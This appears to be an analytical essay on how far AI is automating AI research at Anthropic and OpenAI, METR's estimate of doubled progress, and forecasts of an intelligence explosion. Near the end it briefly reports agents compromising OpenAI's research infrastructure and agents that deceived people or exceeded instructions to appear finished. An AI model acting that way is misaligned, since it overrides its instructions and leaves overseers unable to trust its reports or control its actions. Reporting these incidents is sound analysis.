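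Pooling helps most where a company has many separate projects, each with its own result. It helps much less with the largest training runs. The Llama 3 logs, for example, contain only three serious interventions, however many copies study them.

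## Research automation inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Models get much of their practice at AI research inside the companies that make them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how its staff use its models. Staff at both companies now leave much of the coding and a growing share of running experiments to the models, but they still choose what to work on and which results to believe. The evaluation group METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring whether this automation had made Anthropic's models improve faster.

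### What Anthropic has handed to Claude

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code that never reach the final product.

The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is worth as much as one written before 2025, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is a big one, because when code takes almost no effort to write, more of it is likely to be unnecessary.

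Staff surveys are no stronger evidence. In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of such a claim, under which Anthropic would willingly give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. According to the essay, a speed-up of that kind is very unlikely. A researcher can produce four times as many scripts and charts without making decisions four times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and thought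 the survey provided little evidence about risk.

Anthropic's direct tests are more informative. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to get the same result in less time. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these figures are mainly useful for comparing models and people. Like the NanoGPT speedrun, this task has a clear score.

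Claude has also debugged problems on Anthropic's clusters. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a few lines of text. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic counts such work as open-ended because nobody knew the answer in advance, although the goal of stopping the crashes was clear. By May, Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks, according to another copy of Claude that judged the sessions.

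### Comparing Claude's next step with the researcher's

Deciding what to try next is closer to research taste. To test Claude's ability to do this, Anthropic collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on problems such as a model's poor score on a benchmark. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that took the session off track before it recovered. Several Claude models read only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

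Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had chosen the moments because the researcher went wrong, so the 64% doesn't measure how often Claude's judgement beats a researcher's. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

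Combining the two results gives a rough idea of how Claude might do on a normal day. If a share *q* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, then

share of decisions where Claude's idea is better = 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

If one decision in ten is a detour, Claude has the better idea about 24% of the time. It would have the better idea more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. These figures probably understate Claude's ability slightly, because proposing the same strong move as the researcher doesn't count as a win. Still, a researcher who always followed Claude's advice could lose good moves as well as bad ones, because nobody knows at the time which decisions will turn out to be detours.

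The test has other weaknesses. Nobody carried out Claude's proposals, so a proposal could win by avoiding the known mistake but fail for a different reason when tried. The judge was also a Claude model and could have been biased towards Claude's proposals, although a general bias would have affected its verdicts on the strong moves too. With 129 moments, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points, so the improvement between the two models is likely to be real but not certain.

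By Kahneman and Klein's standard, these decisions are also among the easier ones to learn, because a debugging session often shows within hours whether a step helped. The researcher had already decided that the problem was worth investigating.

The way Anthropic built the test may matter more to Reed's argument than the scores. Anthropic found more than 250 research decisions in three months of ordinary work, each with a record of what led up to it and what happened next, without anyone wearing a camera. Reed thinks the experience behind research skill was mostly never recorded. A company could use the same kind of record as training data, and the record would grow whenever staff used the model. Like screen recordings, though, it would include few choices of research direction.

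### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and announced that month that it had one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, such as post-training Luna from an existing recipe, under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

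By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day a person in the research organisation worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. This measure counts only running time, so an agent that makes no progress all day counts as much as one that solves the problem. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

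OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the categories of Epoch AI's O\*NET for AI R&D. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI counted tokens. A decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said that planning also took up little of people's time. Even if agents made half of OpenAI's plans, planning might still be a small part of their output.

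Agents now provide more of the technical help that used to pass from person to person. Several OpenAI teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working, but attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support have also fallen. Collins's laser builders depended on visits and telephone calls for such help, which an agent can now often provide at OpenAI. This could give young researchers fewer chances to develop taste, since they also pick it up by talking to experienced colleagues.

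People still guide much of the longer work. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine, which probably include many where judgement mattered most.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power grew over the same period, so agents don't explain the whole increase. People set the research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

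### Measuring the pace of progress at Anthropic

More code and more experiments don't necessarily produce better models sooner. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure the progress of Anthropic's models directly, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

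The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. A combined scale is useful because a model that scores 95% on a single test has almost no room left to improve on it. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. A rise of 10 points a year before and 19 points a year after, for example, would mean the pace had increased 1.9 times.

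| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

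Unreleased internal models make it hard to maintain that progress has been steady apart from one large jump at Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a sceptic could see that pattern in the public models alone. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Opus 5.5 in late September to about 1.7 times in the documentation for a later Haiku model.

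Anthropic had been more cautious in August, describing the speed-up from AI in its public risk report as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

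All these estimates depend on tests that a program or a language model can grade, so Reed's warning about misleading test scores applies to them. METR acknowledges that the acceleration may not extend to messier tasks. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work gives some reason for concern, because two models with about the same score on its capability scale performed very differently on the jobs.

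### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace of model improvement doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would still have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level.

METR reached this figure partly by ruling out faster growth in training compute, since companies usually get better models by training them with more computing power. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could "confidently" exclude this cause. Other causes remain possible, such as better data or more experiments. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. The case that AI was the cause is stronger for the months since then, when Claude was doing far more of the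 work.

The rest of METR's reasoning about the cause is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. As a result, outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. The removed evidence might not have settled the question, though, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

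METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities research.

According to Chan and Huamani, METR found no bottleneck, such as a lack of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. A shortage of recorded experience therefore doesn't seem to have slowed the company so far, at least on tasks with a clear score. But a shortage would be least likely to show up on those tasks, because they are the easiest for a company to create its own practice material for. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind METR's finding.

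METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", suggesting this could change soon. So by METR's account, the pace of progress had roughly doubled while people were still doing, or closely directing, the most important work.

### Where models still lag

METR's other assessments from 2026 found a similar gap between agents' performance on scored work and their judgement. Early in the year, METR studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that, when progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement.

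METR updated its tests of public models in November, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which is METR's own line of work. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

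Designing an evaluation is a good test of research taste, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the result could mislead. But usefulness to METR is a high standard, and many first proposals from its own staff might fail it too. The finding is consistent with the results of the whole-project tests at Epoch AI and in the shadow evaluations.

### Faster progress with people still choosing

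Suppose a research leader picks one direction a month because her team needs a month to test each one. If agents cut the testing to a week, she can pick four. The team can then learn up to four times as much in a month if it has enough chips, even though her taste has neither improved nor been automated. She also becomes more important, because the team's work now has to wait for her to choose.

Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because people could spend nearly all their time setting direction while Claude did the rest. It also argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as big as the transformer arrive years apart. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most past efficiency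 gains came from two big changes, which counts against this second argument.

How much of the work people can still be doing depends on how much faster the researchers themselves have become. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

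1. Models improve through more training compute and through better software. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better software needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of the work. Tripling it with the same chips takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times.
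3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This standard is even stricter than Redwood Research's test because it covers the same full range of activities and requires a speed-up more than twice as large.

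By Amdahl's law, if choosing directions and interpreting results once took 10% of researchers' time, and AI hasn't made them any faster, those tasks alone would keep the speed-up below ten times. So if Cotra's figure is right, either those tasks were always a smaller part of the job or AI now helps with them as well. Claude could help without having better taste than the researcher, for example by running a quick test that settles an argument. The figure may also be too high, because it depends on METR's uncertain estimate and on an economic model that may overstate how easily extra work can make up for a shortage of chips.

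If research work had only doubled in speed, people could still be doing up to half of the old job at the old pace. The public evidence doesn't show how close this is to the truth, because METR could not publish its figures for individual stages of training.

### Lack of skill or caution

Neither company has said that its models could choose research directions well if people let them. The models' lack of skill must be part of the reason people keep this role. Anthropic describes large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals, and both companies would have strong commercial reasons to use a model with better judgement if they had one. The 20% result and METR's rejected evaluations also suggest that the models lack this skill.

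Other decisions would probably stay with people however skilled the models became. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Better research taste would not have qualified a model to make that decision, because the question was whether to trust the models. METR's study of the four companies also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. People therefore have good reason to check which results are real, even when the agent knows how to interpret them.

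A company may also keep people in charge because it has little to gain by replacing them. Suppose a researcher takes two days to choose a project that then takes 30. Leaving the choice to an AI would save two days out of 32, or about 6%, and a slightly worse choice could waste the whole month. The company would sensibly wait until the AI was clearly better than the researcher. But if agents and faster experiments cut the project to three days, choosing it would take two of the five days, and the company would be under much more pressure to hand the choice over. OpenAI similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a larger share of its researchers' effort.

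Companies could ask a model to record its own choice before each important research decision, to learn whether people still make these decisions because they are more skilled or because the companies are cautious. This would involve little risk because people would still decide. When the model and the researchers disagreed, the company could sometimes run both projects and compare the results. If the model's choices turned out as well as the researchers', people would be making the decisions for reasons other than skill. Anthropic's next-step test was a small version of this, but it was done after the researchers had made their decisions, and it used a judge's opinion instead of the result of a second project.

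## New techniques that no human has written about

Models at Anthropic and OpenAI speed up research on methods that people have already explained. Millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs explain or use the transformer, and the models have learned from them. If AI systems start inventing techniques of similar importance, the next models will have to master them without such material to learn from. Tom Davidson calls this burden the paradigm tax.

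He accepts this as one of two slowdowns in his September 2026 Forethought essay. The other comes from running out of human work good enough for models to learn from. He thinks both would delay a software intelligence explosion, but that neither would stop it from accelerating.

### The paradigm tax

Davidson expects AI to match human researchers while still learning much less than they do from each example. It will partly make up for this with an enormous amount of relevant material, including human writing about current methods, billions of lines of code, and RL environments that companies have built from real software.

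This material becomes less useful as AI changes how research works. Suppose an AI system replaces attention with something quite different. A model debugging the first large run can't draw on thousands of accounts of how the new design fails, and it may suggest fixes that only suited the old one. A new programming language would similarly weaken models' coding skills, and new ways of organizing research would make the old RL environments less relevant. AI could therefore match people, speed up progress for a while, and then fall behind them again on techniques it had invented.

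An inventor could be bad at using its own invention, because finding something that works takes less understanding than mastering it. Davidson's example is general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

A company could wait to adopt a technique until the benefits outweighed the tax, but it would still lose time by passing up promising methods.

### Why one write-up is not enough

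To teach the next model about an invention, AI could write a paper about it and add the paper to the training data. Davidson thinks a handful of papers would help much less than people expect, because models learned about the transformer from a huge variety of texts, not just the original paper.

An experiment by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, supports him. They chose twelve computer science papers, twelve court opinions and twelve medical case reports, all too new for the OLMo-2 language models to have seen. They continued training the models on different kinds of text about these documents, keeping the total amount of this text the same, and then asked multiple-choice questions. One kind of text was explanations, which another model wrote as blog posts, textbook chapters and forum-style questions and answers. The table shows the results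 for a 7-billion-parameter model in conditions close to ordinary pre-training.

| Added training text | Correct on facts stated in the document | Correct on questions that require inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original document | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

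Repeating the original at each of 100 training steps improved the model's inferences by less than one percentage point, while training on the explanations alone improved them by almost ten. The model also learned more of the original's stated facts from the explanations than from the original itself.

But the best version still got about half the questions wrong. Answering questions about a paper is also easier than using its method in a new experiment, so the loss of research skill could be considerably larger than these scores suggest.

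### How AI could pay the tax

The same study also has a result that favors Davidson's argument, because the explanations did not have to come from a strong model. Lee and colleagues tried eleven models as writers and found that neither a model's size nor its knowledge of the subject made a clear difference. The model that knew least about the documents wrote the explanations that taught best. Writers that produced more text tended to teach better, and a company can easily ask for more text.

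A model that only partly understands a new technique might therefore still write a useful course on it. Lee and colleagues warn that this may not be true in highly specialized fields, where the writer could struggle to understand the source at all. A technique that AI has just invented could pose the same problem. Explanations of it would also leave out whatever the inventor had not noticed, as the papers on Collins's laser did.

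As a model learns more, each further improvement takes much more training text. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a method that picks out the main people, things and ideas in a small collection of texts and has a model write about how they are connected. Training on this writing improved another model's answers about 265 articles and books. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of writing, up to 455 million tokens. On such a curve, going from 45 million tokens to 450 million helps only about as much as going from 4.5 million to 45 million.

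Yang also measured how well a model's own writing can replace real text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained partly on text it had generated from its limited training data got about 43% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. A 6-billion-parameter model got 58%. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that its best way of expanding documents reduced the need for real text by a factor of 1.8. These experiments used general text and small models, so they don't show how large the paradigm tax is, but they suggest that synthetic text can already offset a useful part of it.

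Models can also practise the new technique, since an AI company can run it and see what happens. But as Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a model must sometimes produce a correct solution before training can reward it. If it gets a new technique to work only once in 1,000 attempts, this kind of practice is feasible when each experiment takes five minutes but not when each takes a month. Good explanations could make the first successes more frequent, but they don't guarantee them. Fable 5.1, for example, tried a published training method and gave up.

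Davidson also suggests improving how models learn during a task, so that they can read about a technique and pick it up as they work. He thinks very strong learning of this kind would require models to reason in internal representations instead of words, and plausibly a design change as large as the transformer. In that case, dealing with the tax this way would first require another new paradigm, which would bring its own tax.

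### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson's other slowdown concerns the quality of training data. The human-quality ceiling is the highest quality of data that human experts and the things they have built can provide. An undergraduate's demonstration of how to design an experiment falls below this ceiling, and a leading researcher's is close to it.

Companies have mostly improved their data by filtering out bad text, adapting good text and paying experts. These methods collect skill that already exists. To go beyond the best experts, a company has to construct better examples. One way is to have a model think for a very long time about a problem, then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. Another is to build RL environments that require better software than anyone has written. Both take computing power that the company could otherwise use for experiments.

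AI can learn techniques that human experts don't know, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An expert can set a programming task that she couldn't do herself and still write tests that recognize a correct solution. Training with a clear score also let AlphaZero surpass the best human players. The limits of human expertise should therefore matter less for debugging than for choosing research questions, where even experts struggle to tell whether an answer is right.

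Davidson takes the ceiling seriously because forecasts of an intelligence explosion, including his own, extrapolate from past progress attributed to algorithms, much of which may have come from better data. If data becomes harder to improve, progress will be slower than forecast.

He also points to evidence that the effect may be small. Data has been nearing the ceiling in many areas for some time, yet progress there may not have slowed. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic fits this, though only for well-specified tasks.

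### When a delay ends the acceleration

In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson imagines an intelligence explosion that takes four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a bottleneck, each stage might take 50% longer, so the first would take six months and the second one and a half months, which is still much shorter than the first.

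A longer series shows what this reasoning depends on. It is an original illustration with made-up numbers, not a forecast by Davidson or anyone else. Suppose the first step in AI progress takes 12 months, and each later step of the same size takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. However many steps there are, the total never exceeds 12 / (1 − 0.7), or 40 months. If the tax multiplies the length of the first step by *c*, and this factor grows by *g* at every later step, then

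total time = 12*c* / (1 − 0.7*g*), provided that 0.7*g* is less than 1

| Tax | First four steps (months) | Total tends to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 | 40 months |
| Constant 50% | 18, 12.6, 8.8, 6.2 | 60 months |
| Factor starts at 1 and grows by 1.2 per step | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1 | 75 months |
| Factor starts at 1 and grows by 1.5 per step | 12, 12.6, 13.2, 13.9 | No limit |

As Davidson says, a constant tax delays everything but doesn't stop the acceleration. Nor does a tax that grows slowly enough. In this series, acceleration ends once the tax factor is multiplied by more than about 1.43 (1 / 0.7) at each step, because the tax then lengthens each step by more than better AI shortens it.

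The early steps could be misleading. If a constant 50% tax applied only from the second step onwards, the first three steps would take 12, 12.6 and 8.8 months. The first two times match the last row of the table, where the third step takes 13.2 months, so after two steps it would look as if the acceleration had ended.

The delay might also be fixed instead of a percentage. If every new technique needed three extra months of experiments before models could use it well, the steps would take 15, 11.4, 8.9 and 7.1 months. They would keep getting shorter but never fall below three months, so progress would approach a steady pace instead of exploding. Writing explanations faster would not remove this delay if the models had to wait for the results of large training runs.

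The figure of 0.7 is a generous assumption, since nobody knows whether the steps would get shorter at all. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), written after METR's study of Anthropic, says the new evidence makes an accelerating explosion more likely but that it "could still go either way". If each step took 0.9 times as long as the last, a tax that grew by a factor of only 1.12 per step would end the acceleration.

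### Whether the handicap stays constant

Davidson argues that the lack of human writing about new techniques will be a constant drag on AI self-improvement, because it will recur with every new paradigm, including the transformer's successor and the one after that. He thinks the human-quality ceiling works similarly, because once models pass it, they have to make every further improvement without better human examples.

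The tax could also shrink, because a better way to write explanations or learn from them would help with later techniques too. Davidson credits Carl Shulman with the point that AI should eventually learn new paradigms much faster than people do, since thousands of copies can practise a technique at once and share the results. In the series above, a 50% tax that disappeared after three steps would raise the total from 40 months to only about 53.

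Davidson also considers a case in which the ceiling makes forecasts underestimate progress. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, past progress has had to overcome a little more difficulty each year. Above the ceiling, the difficulty would stop growing, and progress would accelerate more than the old trend suggests. He thinks this is less likely because he sees a fairly sharp difference between collecting human skill and constructing better data from scratch.

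The tax may grow because new techniques build on one another. People have written about nearly everything a model needs to know to understand the first important AI invention, but the fifth might depend on the previous four, which no human has written about. Lee and colleagues found that models did lack some of the background to the documents they were learning, and that adding textbooks on it helped, especially with inference. However, the textbooks gave no consistent advantage over paraphrases when the total amount of text was fixed. Gaps in the models' background knowledge will accumulate unless AI fully makes up for the missing human literature on each invention.

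Another reason comes from how forecasters judge whether progress will accelerate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common estimate:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

In many models, progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Suppose efficiency has been growing at 60% a year and research inputs at 40%, so *r* is 1.5. Suppose also that half of the efficiency growth came from steadily better human data. If AI-made data replaces half of that contribution, efficiency growth falls to 45% and *r* to about 1.1. If it replaces less than a third, *r* falls below 1 and progress stops accelerating.

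Davidson could reply that losing human data makes every step harder by the same factor, which would leave *r* unchanged. That is right if good human data gave AI progress a fixed advantage, but less convincing if progress depended on the data getting better every year. I take the second possibility seriously because companies' annual spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars over two years. Davidson accepts similar reasoning about computing power, where some past gains depended on ever larger training runs, although he now thinks that effect is probably small.

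Reed's doubt is about inventing techniques, which has to happen before anyone can master them. He told Transformer that finding new paradigms is "probably precisely the kind of thing" at which even a very good automated researcher would be weaker. Two models failed to reinvent a recent training method, which is consistent with this. However, estimates of *r* already allow for ideas getting harder to find, so Reed's point lowers them only if AI has more trouble than people with the later, harder ideas. People could supply the new paradigms for a while, but progress would then depend partly on how fast they could think of them.

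### Davidson's estimate of the delay

Davidson expects the two slowdowns to be fairly minor, and would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long, which is 80 months in the illustrative series. The total would stay within that limit if every step took up to twice as long, or if the steps were lengthened by a factor that started at 1 and was multiplied by no more than about 1.21 at each step.

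He bases this on judgement rather than measurements of either slowdown. It seems reasonable for techniques that models can practise in short experiments, because companies can study every failure in their own research and quickly produce new explanations and exercises. I'm less confident about techniques whose value appears only in very large runs, because a model could spend months learning to use one while other models were already inventing its replacement.

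Researchers could test whether the extra practice that models need to use new methods is growing. They could give each new model papers describing several methods published after its training data ended, then measure how much practice it needs to use those methods as well as it uses older ones of similar difficulty. If the extra practice fell from one generation of models to the next, there would be less reason to doubt Davidson's estimate. The test would be most informative if some of the methods depended on other recent inventions, since the extra practice could build up in those cases.

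## How research taste changes forecasts of the speed

Davidson estimated the delay by judgement. Other forecasters write equations for AI progress, some of which include a number for research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that forecasters had always relied on expert judgement for this number, and that TasteVal now provides a measurement.

Taste matters in these equations because experiments take chip time. Suppose a company's cluster can run 100 experiments a month, and the company learns something useful from 10 of them. If it chose experiments well enough to learn from 20, it would progress about as fast as if it had bought a second cluster. Taste matters most in a software intelligence explosion. Once AI writes code almost instantly, chips limit the number of experiments, and a company can speed up mainly by learning more from each one.

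### The taste parameter in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, makes research taste central to its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages. AI first takes over all of a company's coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and then improves itself without people. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of the start of the third stage. In others, the acceleration fades until the company gets more computing power.

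The core of the model is simple:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to research effort ÷ *S*^β

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and chips. *S* is software efficiency, the capability a company gets from each unit of training compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

In this model, doubling taste doubles research effort, but with the 2025 version's default settings, doubling the number of chips raises throughput by at most 57%. This is partly because researchers can't use the results of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time. TasteVal's compute multiplier fits the model fairly well here because it measures time saved on a single chip.

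The model measures taste by how much a researcher gets out of each experiment. The median researcher scores 1, and the best in about a thousand scores around 4. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, that factor is about 1.56. AI's taste is measured on the same scale, and it rises past the best human's as AI becomes more capable. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 56 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher.

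The model's "taste slope" sets how fast AI's research taste improves, and the length of the intelligence explosion is very sensitive to it. In August 2026, three of the model's authors gave their median estimates of the slope. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 3, Brendan Halstead's was 2.69 and Eli Lifland's was 2.3. Lifland had raised his from 2.1 after seeing early results from TasteVal, which also influenced Halstead's estimate.

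These values are partly guesswork. According to the 2025 description, many of the model's numbers are intuitive guesses. A survey of twelve people roughly supported the assumption that each standard deviation counts equally, but only within the human range, which does not extend to nine standard deviations above the median.

The model also has no separate term for data or practice. It assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, so it leaves out Davidson's paradigm tax and any shortage of research experience. Lifland partly corrects for this by hand. In 2025, his median from the model for the full automation of coding was late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data bottlenecks.

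### A taste-only singularity

Better software makes AI more capable, and a more capable AI has better research taste, which helps it find the next software improvement sooner. In a taste-only singularity, this loop alone makes each doubling of AI capability come faster than the one before, without extra chips or better coding.

Whether this happens depends on a race between improving taste and increasingly difficult research. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. The next doubling of efficiency needs 2^β times as much research effort, and better taste supplies 2^*m* times as much. So

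time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(β − *m*)

The table shows the result if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Doublings of taste per doubling of efficiency (*m*) | Length of the first four doublings (months) |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |
| 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 |

A fairly small difference in how fast taste improves therefore determines whether progress explodes or slows down. With Lifland's 2025 values, improvements in taste alone produced a singularity in 38% of simulations. Superintelligence doesn't require such a singularity, since companies can also add chips. His median simulation took five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence.

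The model puts an upper limit on research taste, so an explosion would not continue forever. The August version also includes the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it benefits from better software, which makes the fastest explosions less likely.

One argument for a high limit on research taste is based on differences between people. The best researchers in a field may get ten times as much from their experiments as very good ones, yet their brains are nearly the same size and they have practiced for about as long. If such small differences in brain size and practice matter so much, taste could probably rise far beyond the best human's.

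If this is right, how well a person learns from experience matters more than how much of it she has, which would favour Davidson's hope for better learning algorithms over Reed's emphasis on missing data. But researchers who have worked for the same number of years don't all have the same experience. The best may have had better mentors, more chips or luckier first projects, all of which make a person's taste look better than it is.

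### Putting TasteVal's rate into the model

The AI Futures Model ties taste to general capability rather than to time, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's compute multiplier with its ECI score. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before that. Kokotajlo's parameters from 16 August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his rate with theirs and compared the results over 10,000 simulations.

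| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points for taste to double | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 (2030.5) | late 2028 (2028.9) |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The AI Futures Project estimates that ECI is rising by 15 points a year. At that pace, taste would double about every 6.4 months at Kokotajlo's rate and every 3.7 months at TasteVal's.

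Kokotajlo's parameters suit this comparison because he had not adjusted his slope for the early TasteVal results, so the new forecast doesn't count them twice. But the test and the model are not entirely independent, since Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead all supported TasteVal's design.

### What the faster forecast assumes

Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. Their most important assumption is that the parts of taste they didn't measure, above all choosing which problems to work on, improve as fast as the part they measured.

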